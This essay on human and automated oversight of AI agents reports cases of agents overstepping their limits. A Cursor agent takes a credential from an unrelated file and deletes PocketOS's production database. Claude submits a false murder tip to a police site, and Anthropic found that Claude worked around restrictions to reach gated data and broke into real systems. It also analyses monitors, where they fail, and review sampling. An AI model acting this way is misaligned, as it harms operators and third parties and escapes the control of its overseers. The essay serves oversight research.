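Before auto mode existed, people had already begun to give up approving each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

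Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests that they are still watching. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the same result more sceptically, writing in a heading that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions is compatible with active monitoring but doesn't prove it. Someone who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop an action, so interruptions would rise even if the person watched no more closely. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with drift. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who reach 750 sessions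 may also differ from those who give up earlier. Above all, an interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed, which is what the August experiment measured.

The agent can also ask for help. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight, but according to its documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions. That may remove some useless interruptions, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had wrongly inferred the user's consent, and asking the user could have prevented that mistake.

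### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight damages the abilities it requires. A user who approves a stream of mostly harmless actions stops reading them closely. Over months, someone who no longer does the underlying work also loses the skill needed to recognize a mistake. The paper draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

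They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later models on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

The August study supports the first step of this argument, since refusals fell within a single session. It doesn't test whether people lose skill over months, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Much of the evidence for lasting decline comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen.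 They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but neither shows that people will fail to adapt.

By this argument, auto mode has mixed effects. It follows Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations to automate checks and reserve human attention for decisions that need it, but it also leaves the user with less practice and less knowledge of the run. Claude Code returns to manual approval after twenty blocks, when the agent has repeatedly tried things it shouldn't or the classifier has repeatedly been wrong. The user must then judge the agent's actions, but may not have followed the work for hours. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent has done and can still change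 its course. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users grow complacent.

Users could instead review fewer, more important decisions. For the February study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions from its API, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible. A person who approved only those would see about eight prompts per thousand actions. This resembles the budgets of human attention used in robotics, except that the prompts would depend on whether an action can be undone rather than how unusual it looks. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. This works for edits the user can reverse, but not for actions like deleting a database, which the user would need to review beforehand.

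One of their proposals is to plant known errors, or *canaries*, in the agent's output to check whether a human reviewer is still paying attention. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment worked the same way. An organization that relies on manual approval for its production systems could test its own reviewers with harmless substitutes for dangerous commands, and give reviewers a break or a different task when they start to miss the planted commands. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance instead of improving oversight.

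## Damage done before a correction could arrive

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes in person helps only if someone sees the change before it happens. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and nobody saw the command until the data was gone. In July, a Claude model sent a false murder tip to a police website, and the police did not learn of it for 81 days.

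### A database deleted with one request

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account of the run:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage.
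4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the production database and also its backups, so both went together. The latest backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both rely on Crane's account. Computing adds that a single request caused the damage and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

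The best opportunity for a check before execution to stop the agent was at step 4. The request was for a `volumeDelete` operation, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode would have had good grounds to block it. The volume's identification number would not have shown that it held production data, but that information was not necessary to justify a block. There was an earlier opportunity at step 3, when the agent took a credential from an unrelated file and had not yet done any harm.

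Periodic review would have helped only if it had fallen in the few steps between the agent's decision and its request. Rules that look for loops or stagnation would probably not have fired, because the agent was moving quickly towards a goal. A trigger that adds up noisy scores usually needs several bad ones before it fires. After step 4, even a person watching live could not have stopped the deletion, because it took a single request and could not be interrupted partway. Crane wrote that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is a short detection delay by most standards but was still too long.

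### How long a correction can wait

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls an operation irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the information it has at the time of recovery. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible in this sense, but Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on who has to reverse it and what access they have. Recovery also has limits, because restoring the data did not give PocketOS's customers back the 30 hours.

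Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, so the same deletion would have been easy to undo if someone had made it there. Deletions requested by programs took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window covered only the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to requests from programs. According to a daily.dev summary of Railway's post, the company now also delays the deletion of backups.

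The longest tolerable delay is the time until nobody can undo the harm. If $W$ is that time, $D$ the detection delay and $R$ the time needed to respond and make the repair, a correction after the action works only when

$$D + R \le W.$$

When $W$ is zero, any alarm after the action comes too late, and the only useful correction is a check before execution. The limit depends on the surroundings, not on how suspicious the agent looks, just as the surroundings determine the last moment an aircraft can safely pull up.

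For PocketOS, $D$ was at most ten minutes and $W$, as far as the company could tell at the time, was zero. Under Railway's new rule, $W$ is 48 hours, so a ten-minute delay would leave almost two days for the repair. But PocketOS noticed quickly because a live service had stopped. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens from day to day, and staff need two hours to respond and restore it, they must discover the deletion within 46 hours. A daily review is enough, but only if it also runs on weekends, because a deletion just after a 5 p.m. Friday review would otherwise go unnoticed for 72 hours. A weekly review would catch in time only the deletions made in the 46 hours before it, or 27% of the week.

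An operator can therefore make late correction workable by lengthening $W$ instead of shortening $D$, for example by adding a grace period to deletions or holding outgoing emails for a few minutes. These delays don't depend on the monitor detecting a problem. However, they don't help with harm that begins immediately, such as an outage, so they can't fully replace checking the command.

### Training a monitor to stop in time

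Most training data for safety monitors labels a run or a step as safe or unsafe, which doesn't teach a monitor how long it can wait before intervening. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which an intervention still prevents the harm. In the PocketOS run, the risk was visible by the time the agent went looking for a token, and the deletion request was both the step that broke the rules and the last step at which an intervention could have prevented the harm.

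Their monitor, StepSafe, reads the task and the history before each proposed action, then lets the action run, asks for clarification or stops it. In training, the score for each choice depends on how close the harm is:

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, rules not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the step that breaks the rules, if harm is still some way off | −1 | 0 | +1 |
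| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A question scores best early on, when the answer could still resolve the doubt, but at the last chance to act it scores as badly as doing nothing. Gu and colleagues compare each response only with other responses to the same history, so a later mistake does not count against an earlier correct decision. They also give safe steps and dangerous steps equal total weight, since the far more numerous safe steps would otherwise dominate training.

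This still left too many false alarms, because a safe step has no violation for the monitor to learn from. Gu and colleagues had the monitor study its own false alarms. When it repeatedly flagged one kind of harmless action, it wrote a rule for when such actions are acceptable. The researchers kept the rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms they tested it on and none of a set of similar real violations.

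They tested StepSafe on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. In this table, a harmful run counts as missed if the monitor did not intervene by the last chance:

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
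| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

The smaller StepSafe does better in both columns than StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor by Gu and colleagues' combined measure. ShieldAgent misses very little because it flags almost two thirds of safe runs. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model with a monitoring prompt, beats the smaller StepSafe in both columns, so an operator would choose StepSafe mainly because it is small.

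The effect on timing was modest. With the lessons from violations and false alarms added, the smaller model stopped 29.7% of harmful runs exactly at the last chance, up from 26.9%, and 19.5% two or more steps early, down from 22.8%. Missed runs rose slightly, from 20.2% to 21.3%. A monitor that learns to wait will sometimes wait too long. If $W$ is zero and the loss would be severe, the operator may prefer the earlier stops and accept the interruptions.

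The smaller model flags 20% of safe runs, which would be a heavy burden if harmful runs are rare. With 10 harmful runs in 10,000, it would catch about 7 and flag about 2,000 safe ones, so about one in 280 flagged runs would be harmful. That ratio could be much better in practice, because ordinary work probably looks less suspicious than a benchmark's safe runs. Since the test replays recorded actions, it can't show whether an agent would try another route after a block, or whether anyone would answer the monitor's question usefully.

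### What a rollback can repair

After an agent drifts, an overseer can return it to an earlier point in its history. El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that this does not undo the agent's effects on the world, and they sort drift by what the agent did in the meantime. If the agent only read information and was misled by a passing error, a rollback is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a misleading email that the agent will open again, the agent also needs a warning. If the agent changed something, someone has to repair the change first.

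Their recovery system uses one small model, Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters, in five roles. An outside detector supplies the step at which drift may have begun, and the model works backwards from there:

1. It decides whether the step fits the task.
2. If not, it lists the changes that the agent made at that step.
3. It names the applications involved, so that the system can fetch their documentation.
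4. It uses the documentation to sort the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. When several steps in a row fit the task, it stops searching and either rolls the agent back or sends a report to a person.

The system doesn't undo changes itself. If the agent has changed anything, even reversibly, a person takes over. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic repair to future work, so the experiments cover only drift in which the agent read things but changed nothing.

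They tested recovery on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, and caused the drift by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's history. With GPT-4o as the agent, it completed these shares of the tasks:

| | Cause gone after rollback | Cause still present |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Drift, no recovery | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by untrained Granite | 0% | – |
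| Recovery by trained Granite | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% | 45.0% |

One task is worth 2.5 points, so GPT-4o's recoveries were about as good as having no drift. The trained Granite model came fairly close. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, completed 20.0% of tasks without drift. When the cause of the drift was still present, it completed only 7.5% after Granite's recovery, because it often failed to use the warning.

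These are good results for the easiest kind of damage. In PocketOS's case, the system would have called a person, but Crane already knew by then. Judging whether a change is reversible is the hardest task, and training helped Granite least there relative to the room for improvement. An LLM judge's score for that role rose only from 0.72 to 0.78. Reading data can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a category of incidents in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and rolling back the agent's history would not undo that access.

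### A false tip that nobody was looking for

The same report covers sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might know something about a murder listed on the site.

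Anthropic called the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The spam mark prevented the harm, and Anthropic's oversight played no part. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have wasted time on it within days, so a correction 81 days later would have come far too late.

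Detection was slow because the review that found most of these cases began by looking for other kinds. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic started going through stored transcripts in July, concentrating on cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. It later added runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those that gave it access deliberately. In these too, it looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already disclosed, then for milder ones, so a false tip from a routine web task was among the last things it looked for. This order made sense for finding the worst incidents first, but it left minor ones unread for months.

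A live monitor that checked for the wrong behavior would not have helped either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The Philadelphia run needed internet access, and filling in forms was a natural part of its task, so this classifier would probably have let the tip through.

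Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training. It describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, much as the PocketOS agent did with the token. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, though it expects vague tasks to remain common in real use.

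According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the report. This test is necessary but weak, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo also notes that the report doesn't include the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how many similar actions the review has yet to find.

### Random review of unflagged runs

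A triggered system records its alarms, so people can check which were justified, but it has no record of its misses, because nothing happens when a trigger fails to fire. If someone raises the threshold, there are fewer alarms and a larger share of them may be justified, so the system can seem to improve while it misses more.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The AI-assisted search behind that scan had missed a further set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were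 flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude did not read the other 472 million, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that the scan can be trusted to have flagged the right transcripts.

The remedy is to review a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 runs and 40 of them turn out to be harmful. A reviewer then reads 500 of the 9,800 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and finds 3 more harmful ones. Each stands for 19.6 unflagged runs, so the monitor missed about

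$$3 \times \frac{9{,}800}{500} \approx 59.$$

It caught roughly 40 of 99 harmful runs, although its own log recorded no misses. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 3 cases. The true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 170, though even 12 would be worth knowing about.

The reviewer can sample risky runs more heavily, provided that every run has a known chance of selection. For instance, they might read 10% of the runs that sent something to an outside website and 1% of the rest, counting each miss as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. This sample would have had only a one-in-ten chance of including the Philadelphia run. It is meant to detect form submissions if they are a frequent problem.

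Random review is poor at detecting very rare harm. If 3,000 random transcripts contain no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, there would be about 472,000 incidents among the transcripts that Anthropic's first stage passed over. An operator worried about rare disasters learns more by testing the monitor with planted dangerous actions, like the canaries for human reviewers.

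Economists have also studied when inspections should be randomly timed. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz model a firm that can let its quality slip and an inspector who pays for each inspection. If the main difficulty is keeping up the firm's effort, inspections should be random, with the same probability at every moment, so that the firm never has a safe period after one. If the inspector mainly wants information and the firm needs little pressure, inspections at regular intervals are better. In intermediate cases, the best policy can be a fixed period without inspections, followed by random ones.

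Checking an AI agent at random times helps only if its behaviour depends on when it expects a check. Ordinary drift does not depend on this, so scheduled checks find it sooner, in half the time on average that equally frequent random checks take if every check detects any drift present. Reviewers should choose runs at random in either case, because a reviewer who always reads the first runs of the day may see only the jobs that start overnight. If deletions have a 48-hour grace period, an operator could review a random sample of unflagged runs every morning, including weekends, and still have time to restore any wrongly deleted data they find.
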